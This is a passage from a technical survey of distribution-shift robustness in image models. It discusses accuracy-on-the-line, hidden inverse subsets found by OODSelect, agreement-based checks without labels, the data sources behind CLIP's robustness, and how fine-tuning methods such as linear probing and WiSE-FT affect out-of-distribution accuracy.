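Wrong labels in the training data can also turn the slope negative. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) used a version of the satellite data in which the correct label is tied to the region of the world, and gave training images a wrong label with probability one half. They then fine-tuned more than 400 networks and tested them on the original WILDS test images.

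| Training labels | Did the networks fit every training label? | Relation between ID and OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Yes | Positive |
| Noisy | Yes | Negative |
| Noisy | No | Positive but weaker |

The spurious link to the region was therefore not enough to reverse the trend. Neither was the noise, as long as training stopped before the networks memorised it. In a second experiment with coloured handwritten digits, the slope was positive at low rates of label noise and negative at high ones.

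Under the proposed mechanism, a network has to use incidental details to fit a mislabelled image, because nothing relevant in the image supports the label. Sanyal and colleagues call these details nuisance features. Each has little effect on familiar data, but if a shift moves many of them in an unfavourable direction, their combined effect can outweigh that of the relevant features.

They prove a version of this for linear classifiers. Let $n$ be the number of nuisance features in use, with weights between $\tau$ and $M$ in size. The shift pushes them against the classifier by an average of $\gamma$, with random variation $\sigma$, and $C$ is the highest score that the classifier gives to any input. An input that the classifier had correctly placed in the positive class then ends up on the wrong side with a probability of at least

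$$1 - e^{-\Gamma}, \qquad \Gamma = \frac{n\,(\tau\gamma - C/n)^2}{2\sigma^2M^2}.$$

With $\tau = M = \sigma = 1$, $\gamma = 0.3$ and $C = 10$, the bound is 22% with 50 nuisance features, 86% with 100 and 99.8% with 200.

More training data can make this worse. If a fixed share of the labels is wrong, a larger training set contains more wrong labels, and the classifier uses more nuisance features to memorise them. In a simulation by Sanyal and colleagues, adding data raised ID accuracy whether or not the labels were noisy, but lowered OOD accuracy when they were. With the unaltered satellite data, by contrast, training on more images had raised accuracy on both tests and kept the networks on the line.

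Corrupting half the labels is extreme, and both datasets contain a planted spurious correlation. Ordinary label errors don't seem to be enough to break the linear relation. ImageNet's training labels presumably contain errors, as its validation labels do, yet ImageNet networks follow the ImageNetV2 line closely.

### Searching a test set for the opposite trend

In the background example, a rise in overall OOD accuracy can also hide a drop on some of the photographs. Suppose only a fifth of the new photographs have swapped backgrounds. Raising the background weight from 0 to 0.5 then raises overall OOD accuracy from 84.1% to 86.3%, along with ID accuracy, but lowers accuracy on the swapped photographs from 84.1% to 67.3%.

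Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, looked for such hidden groups in existing benchmarks. Their algorithm, OODSelect, needs no information about the images beyond which models get them right:

1. Train hundreds or thousands of varied models on the ID data and measure each one's ID accuracy.
2. Run them all on the OOD test set and fill in a matrix $Z$, where $Z_{ij}$ is 1 if model $i$ classifies example $j$ correctly and 0 otherwise.
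3. Give every example a weight $s_j$ between 0 and 1. The accuracy of model $i$ on the selected examples is then $\sum_j Z_{ij}s_j / \sum_j s_j$.
4. Adjust the weights by gradient descent to minimise

$$\mathrm{corr}\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{ID}},\, \mathrm{acc}^{s}_{\text{OOD}}\big) + \lambda\Big(S - \sum_j s_j\Big)^2,$$

with both accuracies on the probit scale. The last term keeps the selection close to a chosen size $S$.

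5. Recalculate the correlation on the selected examples with models that played no part in the selection.

A correlation below −0.3 counts as an inverse relation. The table gives the largest subset with such a relation in each test set.

| OOD test set | Examples | Largest inverse subset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from another hospital system | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| Online comments about other demographic groups | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
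| Tumour slides from one hospital | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| Tumour slides from another hospital | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Photographs from another collection (VLCS) | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Wildlife photographs from another camera | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| Sketches, after training on other kinds of picture (PACS) | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

The X-ray models were trained on four collections to detect whether an image shows any abnormality. The correlation between ID and OOD accuracy was 0.86 on the full test set but −0.60 on the subset of 55,000 images. The other 16,433 images must therefore account for the positive trend. If a better model loses one point on the subset, it must gain more than 3.3 points on the rest for its overall accuracy to rise.

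The correlation measures how consistently the better models do worse on those 55,000 images. It doesn't measure how much worse they do, and the difference could be small.

It is also unclear what the selected X-rays have in common. Salaudeen and colleagues report only small differences between the subset and the full dataset, although they call their subsets semantically coherent. One label for conditions of the membrane around the lungs has a prevalence of 68% in the subset and 61% overall, and the share of images without a finding is almost the same (39% and 38%). For the datasets of ordinary photographs, they asked language models to describe how the selected images differed from the rest and got no consistent answers.

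### Would any search find such a subset?

The negative correlation also appeared in the models held out in step 5. It appeared more weakly when the models used for selection and those used for testing came from different families, such as ResNets and transformers. The search therefore did not merely exploit chance patterns in the answers of particular models, which was a risk because a test set of 71,433 images has so many possible subsets.

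Random subsets kept the full set's strong positive correlation. Subsets of the most frequently misclassified images had a correlation near zero, so OODSelect isn't just collecting hard images. Rank correlations showed the same pattern, so a few outlier models aren't the cause. When OODSelect searched for subsets of different sizes, the images it selected also overlapped more than expected by chance.

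These controls show that the reversal is real, but a reversal on some subset is easy to find. Let $p_j(a)$ be the share of models with ID accuracy $a$ that classify example $j$ correctly. Accuracy on a subset is the average of these curves over its examples. If every curve rises with $a$, every average rises too, and no subset can show a negative trend on new models. If one curve falls, a tiny subset containing that example will show a negative trend. A wrong label can make a curve fall, because better models recognise the object more often and so are marked wrong more often.

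The size of the subset is therefore the important result. In PACS, the correlation is 0.81 on all the sketches, about zero on a selection of 60% of them, and clearly negative only on 6% to 8%. A few hundred badly labelled or unusual sketches could explain the negative correlation, but such images could hardly explain a subset containing 77% of the X-rays. Different labelling habits still could, since two hospital systems may disagree about what counts as a finding. That would be concept shift, which could lower a model's accuracy even if the model used no shortcut.

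Vision-language models used zero-shot generally scored higher on the selected subsets when their ID accuracy was higher. The weakest correlation on each dataset ranged from 0.62 on VLCS to 1.00 on the tumour slides, and was 0.94 on the X-rays. If most of the selected labels were wrong, zero-shot models with higher ID accuracy should have scored lower on these subsets, so the reversal seems to come from training on the ID data. Salaudeen and colleagues warn against reading the positive correlation as robustness, because the ID data and the selected subsets are either both new to these models or both in their training data. In a two-class task, a general tendency to answer "no finding" would also move both scores together.

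Salaudeen and colleagues write in the preprint that the positive correlation is "often an artifact" of combining different examples. In the abstract of the later conference version, they write more cautiously that it "can be" one.

### Do benchmarks with a line test the wrong thing?

In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (2025), Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues argue that benchmarks that show the linear relation are unsuitable for testing robustness to spurious correlations. They derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to expose a model's reliance on a spurious feature, and show that the relation disappears when these conditions hold. An earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, states one such condition, that the link between the label and the non-causal features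 must reverse in the new data or become weak enough relative to the noise.

The background example shows how weak is weak enough. If backgrounds keep a fraction $r$ of their link to the label, the classifier with weight $w$ has

$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{OOD}}) = \frac{1+rw}{\sqrt{1+w^2}}.$$

With $w = 0.5$, the classifier that uses the background beats one that ignores it whenever $r$ is above 0.24. The link has to lose about three quarters of its strength before the shortcut lowers test accuracy.

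Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a set of X-rays in which many patients with a collapsed lung already had a chest tube, which doctors insert after diagnosis. A network that relies on the tubes would score well at any hospital that also X-rays patients after treatment, but would miss the untreated patients who need a diagnosis.

Salaudeen and colleagues checked the leading datasets and found that most still show the linear relation. They recommend building tests around natural interventions, such as a pandemic. Stanford HAI reports that they also advise preferring benchmarks that don't show the linear relation and being wary of averages across datasets.

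One reply is that a benchmark showing the linear relation may represent the shifts that people commonly face. Koh and colleagues chose the WILDS splits to resemble real uses, and the WILDS satellite data follow a line closely. If a background usually appears with the same animal in the new place too, a model that uses the background makes fewer errors. Salaudeen and colleagues discuss a related view, that a correlation which holds in aggregate isn't spurious. They answer that some correlations, such as the one between occupation and gender, persist in both training and test data because the bias behind them is widespread. A model that relies on such a correlation looks accurate overall but still fails people who don't fit the pattern.

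A benchmark built around cases where the linear relation reverses would exaggerate the loss at a typical new site. But a test that rewards shortcuts can't show that a training method has removed them. This limitation might help explain why methods meant to remove shortcuts rarely beat ordinary training, though it can't be the whole explanation. CORAL still scored 11 points below ordinary training on the tumour slides, where there is no linear relation.

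The absence of a linear relation is also a poor criterion by itself for choosing a benchmark. Having only a handful of slides or unevenly distributed noise can break the linear relation without any spurious correlation, so this criterion will also select some benchmarks that are merely noisy.

### Checking for a line without labels

Checking whether accuracy follows a line normally requires labelled OOD data. Baek and colleagues found that agreement between networks, which can be measured without labels, tends to follow a line on the same datasets where accuracy does. They call this pattern agreement on the line, and they also used agreement to estimate accuracy.

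| Shift | $R^2$ for accuracy | $R^2$ for agreement |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.997 | 0.993 |
| Satellite images, later years | 0.998 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-10 with simulated snow | 0.974 | 0.974 |
| Wildlife photographs, new cameras | 0.738 | 0.424 |
| Tumour slides, new hospital | 0.263 | 0.226 |

A hospital with unlabelled slides could run several networks on them and plot how often each pair agrees on these slides against how often it agrees on the original ones. If the points were not close to a line, that would be a reason not to choose a network by its ID accuracy. Methods that estimate accuracy from a network's confidence don't provide this check, and three of them were off by 12 to 14 points on average on the tumour slides, compared with 5.5 for the refined agreement method.

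The link between the two lines has been observed but not proven. It also holds for pairs of bad networks, so it isn't simply a result of good networks agreeing because they are right. But agreement doesn't depend on the labels, so it can't detect concept shift. Measuring agreement on the full X-ray test set also probably wouldn't reveal the 55,000 images on which the trend reverses.

Fine-tuned copies of one pretrained model stay close to their shared starting point, so they tend to make the same mistakes on new data. Their agreement then falls less than their accuracy, and the method predicts too small a loss. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (Saxena, Kim and colleagues, 2024) compared three ways of making the copies differ: starting the last layer from random weights, changing the order of the training examples, and training each copy on a different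 random tenth of them. The table shows the average error of the accuracy or F1 estimate, as a percentage of the true value.

| What differs between copies | CIFAR-10 with corruptions | Questions about Amazon reviews | Questions about Reddit posts | Sentence pairs from another dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the last layer | 14.6 | 6.3 | 3.5 | 11.7 |
| Order of the examples | 37.0 | 10.3 | 9.6 | 15.4 |
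| Choice of examples | 35.9 | 16.2 | 13.9 | 15.5 |

The image classifiers used CLIP's features, and the language models were GPT-2 and OPT. Only randomly initialized last layers reliably made the agreement line match the accuracy line. Networks trained from scratch don't need this precaution, because long training makes them differ anyway. On tumour slides, neither accuracy nor agreement followed a line for the CLIP-based classifiers, so the missing agreement line still correctly indicated a missing accuracy line. Saxena and colleagues also found that fine-tuned versions of different language models can share one line, so it is possible to use models that other people have already trained.

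Agreement was much less helpful in a recent test of vision-language models. In *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, Mohammad and Younis (2026) asked open models whether a photograph contained a given object, which was either random or suggested by the scene, such as a remote control in a living room. Across 18 models, error on random objects was almost unrelated to how often a model reported a suggested object that was absent (rank correlation −0.15).

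Mohammad and Younis built test sets in which the scene suggests the wrong answer to 80% of the questions. On photographs from OpenImages, the model with the lowest error on ordinary questions did 13.6 points worse than the best available model. They also tried nine methods of choosing a model without labels, including one based on agreement. Even the best method picked a model 11.6 points worse than the best available one.

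Their own method measures how much each model relies on the scene. They erase an object from 100 labelled images, leave its surroundings in place, and count the extra errors. The predicted error on a new test set is then

$$\text{predicted error} = \text{error on ordinary questions} + \text{reliance} \times \text{share of misleading questions}.$$

A separate detector estimates the share of misleading questions, and it needs 650 to 1,200 labelled examples of its own. On new photographs from OpenImages and a second collection, using this formula to choose a model lowered the chosen model's error from 30.4% to 18.8%. On a third collection, COCO, the formula did not clearly help, because nearly every candidate model answered the misleading questions correctly.

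## How pretraining data and fine-tuning change robustness

Models trained for a task on data from a single source usually follow a common line. In the Gaussian case described earlier, a model can deviate from that line if some of its training data resemble the new source. Pretraining on images from across the web makes this likely, and has produced large gains in effective robustness. Much of the gain disappears when the comparison accounts for the data a model has already seen, and ordinary fine-tuning can remove more of it.

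### How CLIP learns and what it gained

CLIP has one network for images and one for text, and it learned from 400 million web images and the text that accompanied them. For each image, it had to pick the right text out of 32,768 randomly sampled ones. If $s_{ij}$ is the scaled similarity between the vectors that the two networks produce for image $i$ and text $j$, training reduces

$$-\ln \frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}}},$$

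which is close to zero when the right text is much more similar to the image than the other texts are. Researchers call this a contrastive loss. Zero-shot classification uses the same comparison, with one caption for each class.

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* reports that zero-shot CLIP shrinks the gap between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy under natural shift by up to 75%. On ImageNetV2, the gap shrinks by only about half. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) reports that CLIP models lose about 6 points on ImageNetV2, while most ImageNet models lose about 12.

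In its announcement of CLIP, OpenAI conjectured that ordinary networks "cheat" on a benchmark, like a student who studies only past exams. To test this, the CLIP team used ImageNet to fit a linear classifier to the model's image vectors. ImageNet accuracy rose by 9.2 points, but average accuracy on seven shifted datasets did not improve. The gap between the two therefore widened by about nine points, although the model was no worse on the shifted data. Some of the ImageNet gain may come from learning the habits of its labellers, which would help little on other datasets.

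### Text, loss function or data

CLIP differed from earlier models in the number and source of its training images, its use of text during both training and testing, and its loss function. Fang and colleagues tried to find out which of these differences mattered. They ruled out the number of images because Taori and colleagues and Miller and colleagues had already found that training on a random subset of a dataset lowers accuracy without changing effective robustness.

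To isolate the effect of text, Fang and colleagues recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet training images. For 94% of these images, the text contained the name of the class. They trained CLIP models on the images with this text, and ordinary classifiers on the same images with class labels. CLIP trained with the full text reached 31.5% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 48.7% for a classifier. On most shifts, however, the two kinds of model followed roughly the same line, well below OpenAI's CLIP. Starting from the text network of OpenAI's CLIP, which had learned from 400 million captions, raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

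Fang and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, removing most of the text from YFCC-15M, a dataset of about 15 million captioned Flickr images that does make CLIP models more robust. They took a network trained on the images alone and fine-tuned it as an ordinary classifier on the 11% of images whose title or description named exactly one ImageNet class.

| Training on YFCC-15M | ImageNet accuracy | Average accuracy on shifted tests |
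|---|---|---|
| CLIP, with all captions | 37.9% | 19.9% |
| Images alone, then class labels taken from captions | 35.7% | 18.8% |

The two models had similar effective robustness. The wording of the captions used at test time didn't explain CLIP's advantage either. In more than a hundred trials, some wordings raised effective robustness, but only by lowering accuracy, as mixing in random guesses would. Networks trained on ImageNet images with other contrastive losses had little or no effective robustness.

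The remaining explanation is the source of the images. The models trained on captions were far weaker than the best version of CLIP, so these experiments could have missed a benefit of language that appears only at a larger scale. But in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021) found that a large model trained without captions matched CLIP's effective robustness on ImageNetV2. The model was trained on JFT, Google's collection of 300 million labelled images, and they used it zero-shot by matching JFT's classes to ImageNet's. Its ImageNet accuracy was about 5 points below CLIP's.

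### Mixing data sources

To compare sources of training images, Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Quality Not Quantity*, trained separate CLIP models on six collections, each with 5 to 15 million captioned images. The images came from Flickr (YFCC), Reddit (RedCaps), Wikipedia, the stock-photo site Shutterstock, and a broader range of web pages (LAION and Conceptual Captions).

No source was best on every shift, so no single measure of dataset quality determines robustness to all of them. On ImageNetV2, models from all six sources fell on the same line. Shutterstock gave the best results on sketches, and Reddit gave the highest effective robustness on ObjectNet. On ImageNet-R, which includes cartoons and toys, Shutterstock and the two web collections did much better than the rest.

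Models trained on a mixture of two data sources were less robust than models trained on the better source alone. When Nguyen and colleagues trained models on 7.5 million images from YFCC and 7.5 million from LAION, the line relating accuracy on the original test set to accuracy under shift fell between the lines for the two sources. Training on all 30 million images produced nearly the same line. As they varied the proportions, the line moved smoothly from one source's to the other's.

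Adding pretraining data from a less suitable source can therefore reduce effective robustness to a particular shift. But a developer who doesn't know which shift to expect might prefer a mixture of sources, because the best source for one shift can be poor for another.

Nguyen and colleagues also found that when they averaged the outputs of two models trained on separate sources, the combination fell on the same line as a model trained on both. A developer can use this to estimate the effect of adding a new source without retraining on the enlarged dataset.

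### Training without drawings

Web collections contain many drawings, so their training data already includes the kind of image that makes up ImageNet-Sketch and much of ImageNet-R. An earlier study removed the training images most similar to the test images and found that CLIP trained on the rest still did well. But at least 6.4% of the remaining 187 million images were renditions, such as sketches, paintings and simplified graphics.

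Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, removed an entire style of image from the pretraining data. They labelled 19,000 images from LAION and 12,000 from test sets as natural, rendition or ambiguous, and used the labels to build classifiers to sort the rest. They made the classifiers strict enough that about 98% of the images placed in a category would belong there. The classifiers identified 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions among about 200 million LAION images.

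They then trained CLIP models from scratch on datasets of 57 million images. The table shows average accuracy on test sets from which they had also removed images of the wrong style.

| Training images | Natural test images | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Natural, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Without renditions in training, accuracy on renditions fell by more than half. The strict sorting had also removed many ambiguous images, such as collages, but this is unlikely to have caused any of the loss, because the dataset in the second row did as well as the random sample without having ambiguous images added back. On most rendition tests, models trained only on natural images had about 40% of the accuracy of models trained on random LAION samples, and this changed little as the training sets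 grew from 4 to 57 million images.

Effective robustness on renditions fell too, but on photographs from ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A it was about the same as for models trained on unfiltered LAION. Exposure to drawings therefore explains much of CLIP's advantage on drawings, but not on photographs. LAION may contain photographs much like ObjectNet's, which this experiment did not remove.

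Training on photographs helped somewhat with renditions. Models trained on more photographs needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions. But Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that training on even very large datasets has not solved generalization to a new style. OpenAI had reported a similar weakness in the original CLIP, which was only 88% accurate on a standard set of handwritten digits, where people score 99.75%. OpenAI attributes this to poor generalization to images that the pretraining data don't cover.

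### Which test counts as in-distribution

CLIP's effective robustness also depends on the choice of in-distribution (ID) test set. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) compared models trained on ImageNet with CLIP models trained on YFCC, using ImageNetV2 as the shifted test set. With ImageNet as the ID test set, the YFCC models mostly had higher effective robustness than the ImageNet models. With held-out YFCC images as the ID test set, the ranking reversed.

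A made-up example shows how this can happen. Both models below have the same accuracy on the shifted data.

| | ImageNet test | YFCC test | Shifted test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained on ImageNet | 70% | 50% | 60% |
| Model trained on YFCC | 50% | 70% | 60% |

Each model looks better when the ID test comes from data it wasn't trained on. The YFCC model does surprisingly well under shift when ImageNet is the ID test, gaining 10 points while the ImageNet model loses 10. The ImageNet model seems more robust when the ID test is YFCC instead.

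Shi and colleagues therefore predict shifted accuracy from both ID accuracies, $x$ and $y$:

$$\mathrm{logit}\,\beta(x,y) = w_x\,\mathrm{logit}(x) + w_y\,\mathrm{logit}(y) + b.$$

The baseline is now a plane instead of a line, with weights $w_x$ and $w_y$ and constant $b$ fitted to models trained on either source or on a mixture. For models trained on 15 million LAION images or fewer, effective robustness changed as follows.

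| Shifted test | ImageNet as the only ID test | ImageNet and LAION as ID tests |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | +1.4 | 0.0 |
| ImageNet-R | +9.5 | −0.7 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | +8.7 | −1.1 |
| ObjectNet | +4.2 | +1.8 |
| Average | +6.0 | 0.0 |

The original difference between the groups was larger than the table suggests, because the ImageNet models averaged −5.1 points on the same baseline with one in-distribution (ID) test. With two ID tests, they also averaged zero. In a separate comparison, the average for YFCC models fell from 2.6 points to 0.8.

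Adding a second predictor never makes a fit worse, but here it improved the fit greatly, raising $R^2$ on ImageNet-R from 0.22 to 0.98. The plane also worked fairly well for downloaded LAION models that were not used to fit it, reducing their average effective robustness from 22.6 points to 1.3. However, they were still 7.5 points above the plane on ImageNet-R and slightly below it on sketches and ObjectNet.

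These results are compatible with those of Fang and colleagues. Training data can greatly raise accuracy on the shifted test, and accuracy on held-out data from the same source as the training data can predict that gain. LAION's held-out images presumably include drawings, so using them as a second ID test partly controls for a model's skill with drawings. Whether to control for this depends on the purpose. A company that needs to classify sketches should care that the LAION model gets more of them right, but a researcher looking for a training method that works on unfamiliar data has much less reason to credit CLIP's method.

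Shi and colleagues' approach requires a test set from each model's training source, so researchers can't apply it directly to models with private training data, such as OpenAI's original CLIP.

### When ImageNet pretraining moves models off the line

Pretraining changes the line relating ID to OOD accuracy on some datasets but not others. Miller and colleagues fine-tuned ImageNet-pretrained networks on other tasks and compared them with networks trained only on the task data. The pretrained networks did better on both ID and OOD tests. They stayed on the same line as the other networks on CIFAR-10 and the satellite images, but followed a different one on wildlife photographs from new cameras.

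Miller and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that camera angle may explain the difference. ImageNet shows animals and objects from many angles, while each wildlife camera has a fixed view. A network pretrained on ImageNet may therefore be more robust to a new camera position. Satellite images all show the ground from above, so pretraining on other viewpoints would help less.

The CIFAR-10 result is surprising because pretraining does not favor the original test over the rebuilt one. To see whether fine-tuning does, Miller and colleagues also evaluated ImageNet networks zero-shot on CIFAR-10, restricting their predictions to the relevant classes. The accuracies of these networks on the two tests followed a different line from the usual one, closer to equal accuracy. Training on CIFAR-10 therefore seems to account for part of the usual drop.

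The zero-shot networks still did worse on the rebuilt test, which suggests its images are also harder for networks. Zero-shot CLIP was only slightly above the ordinary line and was below the ImageNet networks, so a broader training set didn't guarantee more effective robustness on this shift.

### Effective robustness peaks during fine-tuning

Andreassen and colleagues measured the effective robustness of pretrained networks after every pass through the CIFAR-10 or ImageNet training data during fine-tuning. It rose, peaked partway through, and then declined. Networks that started from random weights never had much effective robustness. After fine-tuning on ImageNet, a large network pretrained on JFT had none left on ImageNetV2 but kept some on ObjectNet and ImageNet-R.

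ID and OOD accuracy both kept rising during the decline, but OOD accuracy rose more slowly than the baseline predicts for such a gain in ID accuracy. Stopping at the peak would therefore give the highest effective robustness but not the most accurate network.

At the peak, the networks also made different mistakes from ordinary ones. The standard comparison models all misclassified the same 4.8% of ImageNet test images. The best JFT network at its peak got 10% of those images (237) right, and zero-shot CLIP got about 8%. This breaks one of Mania and Sra's conditions for a linear trend, that weaker models seldom correctly classify images that stronger ones get wrong. By the end of fine-tuning, the JFT network's mistakes looked much more like those of ordinary networks.

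One possible explanation is that the network forgets what it learned in pretraining. Andreassen and colleagues tested this with a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet. Fine-tuning it to 92% accuracy on CIFAR-10 lowered its ImageNet accuracy from 69% to 39%. Mixing ImageNet images into the fine-tuning data kept ImageNet accuracy at 63% but didn't help the network retain more effective robustness. Keeping the old class labels didn't help either. Training on harder examples raised effective robustness but lowered final accuracy, and varying the difficulty during training didn't solve the problem.

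### How fine-tuning distorts features

Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, explain how full fine-tuning can also reduce OOD accuracy itself, compared with the simpler method of linear probing. Linear probing freezes the pretrained network and trains only a new last layer, called the head. Full fine-tuning trains the head and all the layers below it together. The head usually starts with random weights or zeros, so its early predictions are poor, and full fine-tuning changes the pretrained features to compensate.

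Their theory covers a linear network with output $v^\top Bx$, where $B$ turns the input $x$ into features and $v$ is the head. With inputs $X$ and correct answers $Y$, the gradient of the squared error with respect to $B$ has the form

$$\nabla_B L = 2v\,(XB^\top v - Y)^\top X.$$

The last factor in the gradient is the training data $X$, so gradient updates change the features only along directions that occur in that data. Features along other directions stay the same, while the head adapts to the changed features.

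For example, suppose the correct answer is $2x_1 + 2x_2$, but every training input has $x_2 = 0$. The pretrained feature is $x_1 + x_2$, which only needs to be doubled to give the correct answer. The head starts at zero.

| Method | Final head | Final feature | Output for (1, 0), familiar | Output for (0, 1), new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probing | 2 | $x_1 + x_2$ | 2 | 2 |
| Full fine-tuning | 1.25 | $1.60x_1 + x_2$ | 2 | 1.25 |

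Both methods fit the training data exactly. With very small training steps, full fine-tuning changes the squares of the head and of the feature's first weight by equal amounts, so both contribute to doubling the output. The second weight never changes, because $x_2$ is always zero in training. The head is then too small for the new input, and the model outputs 1.25 instead of 2.

Kumar and colleagues tested the prediction on ten shifts between image datasets. Linear probing gave higher out-of-distribution accuracy than fine-tuning on eight of them. Fine-tuning did better on CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, which closely resemble the original data.

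The measurements only partly support the mechanism. In one animal-classification task, fine-tuning moved the features of familiar images by an average distance of 0.0188 and those of OOD images by 0.0167. The features of familiar images moved farther, as predicted, but those of OOD images moved almost as far, whereas in the simple example the unfamiliar direction doesn't change at all.

Distorted features also can't fully explain the loss of effective robustness. When Kumar and colleagues adapted a CLIP model to ImageNet, linear probing gave 79.7% accuracy on ImageNet and 69.7% on ImageNetV2, while fine-tuning gave 81.7% and 71.5%. The baseline that Andreassen and colleagues fitted predicts 68.4% and 70.9% on ImageNetV2, so the two models exceed it by only 1.3 and 0.6 points. Linear probing therefore kept little effective robustness on this shift, even though it left the features unchanged.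 Keeping the features intact did make a large difference on ImageNet-R, where linear probing reached 70.6% and fine-tuning 52.4%.

### Training the last layer first

If a poor starting head causes the distortion, a better one should prevent much of it. Kumar and colleagues therefore recommend linear probing followed by full fine-tuning. In the small example, linear probing sets the head to 2 before fine-tuning begins. This leaves no training error, so fine-tuning changes nothing and the answer for the new input stays correct.

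The combined method also worked on real networks.

| Test | Full fine-tuning | Linear probing | Linear probing, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average ID accuracy, six datasets | 85.1% | 82.9% | 85.7% |
| Average OOD accuracy, ten shifts | 59.3% | 66.2% | 68.9% |
| CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1 | 92.3% | 82.7% | 93.5% |
| CIFAR-10 to STL, another photograph collection | 82.4% | 85.1% | 90.7% |
| Sketches to photographs, clip art and paintings | 55.5% | 79.7% | 80.7% |
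| Satellite images, North America to Africa and Europe | 32.0% | 36.6% | 36.8% |

One task, which trains on sketches, strongly affects the comparison between plain fine-tuning and linear probing. Fine-tuning also did worse on that task's ID test, perhaps because there were only about 20,000 training images. Without that task, linear probing's average OOD advantage shrinks from 6.9 points to 5.0.

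Fine-tuning had lower OOD accuracy than linear probing even when Kumar and colleagues stopped it early, using the OOD test itself to choose the stopping point and learning rate. It averaged 61.3%, compared with 67.1% for linear probing. But linear probing does better only if the pretrained features are good. With a weaker pretrained network on the animal task, linear probing had an OOD accuracy of 66%, compared with 71% for fine-tuning.

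### Averaging the weights before and after

*Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (2021) proposes a different remedy, WiSE-FT, which leaves fine-tuning itself unchanged. The developer keeps a copy of the zero-shot model's weights $\theta_0$, fine-tunes the model to get new weights $\theta_1$, and averages the two:

$$\theta = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_1.$$

The combined model equals the zero-shot model when $\alpha = 0$ and the fine-tuned model when $\alpha = 1$. It is a single network, so running it takes no more compute than running either one.

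Averaging the weights of the zero-shot and fine-tuned models works because the fine-tuned model started from the zero-shot one, and accuracy stays high all along the straight path between their weights. Averaging two unrelated networks usually produces one that performs no better than a random network. *Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning* (2023) reports that a value of $\alpha$ near 0.5 usually gives higher accuracy than the fine-tuned model on both ID and OOD data.

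Shi and colleagues compared the two methods on CLIP models they had fine-tuned on ImageNet. The table shows average effective robustness across four shifts, in percentage points.

| Pretraining data | Method | ImageNet as the only ID test | Two ID tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| YFCC | Ordinary fine-tuning | −1.0 | −0.3 |
| YFCC | WiSE-FT | +3.3 | +1.6 |
| LAION | Ordinary fine-tuning | −1.3 | +2.0 |
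| LAION | WiSE-FT | +8.3 | +4.7 |

Weight averaging did better by both measures, but its advantage was smaller with two in-distribution tests. For the LAION models, most of the remaining gain was on sketches (+10.2 points) and ImageNet-R (+7.4), with less than one point on ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet. Shi and colleagues draw no firm conclusion from this gain because it is unclear what an averaged model's training distribution is.

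The method also needs a zero-shot model that can do the task. On the tumour slides, *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2023) reports that zero-shot CLIP scored 50.5% on the ID test and 51.6% on the OOD test, hardly better than guessing. Such a model has little ability to preserve by averaging it with a fine-tuned one. Some fine-tuning methods may also move the weights too far for averaging to work well. *Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning* suggests this is why a middle value of $\alpha$ was less suitable for its method, which trains on partly masked images.

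### A later comparison with the opposite result

Freezing the features may not protect OOD accuracy. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) tested seven fine-tuning strategies on six training domains. Linear probing, which freezes the features, had the lowest OOD accuracy, at 61% (± 5 points), and full fine-tuning had the highest, at 73% (± 2 points). The other strategies differed little.

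The paper argues that OOD performance depends on transferable features that fine-tuning hardly damages, whereas Kumar and colleagues hold that fine-tuning distorts them. Both could be right for different tasks, since Kumar and colleagues also found that fine-tuning does better than linear probing when the pretrained features are poor or the shift is small. The 2025 figures are also the highest reached during training, and a developer without labelled OOD data couldn't tell when to stop. However, Kumar and colleagues gave fine-tuning the same advantage in their early-stopping test, and linear probing still did better.

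Doerksen and Kerner (2026) tested satellite models and found that they also lost accuracy under shift, regardless of the fine-tuning method. So a fine-tuning method that improves accuracy on ImageNet's drawings and toys may not improve it on satellite images from a new region or sensor.

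## Whether the gap shrinks as models grow

The largest image models now have billions of parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and learn from billions of web images. They are far more accurate on every shifted ImageNet test than the networks of 2019. Whether they have closed the gap depends on the measure. A larger model can lose fewer percentage points, have a lower error ratio, or rise above the trend for ordinary networks, and these needn't happen together. In the Gaussian example with a slope of 0.7, only the loss in percentage points improved. On ImageNetV2, larger models roughly follow that pattern, but on some harder tests they improve more.

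### The strongest image encoders

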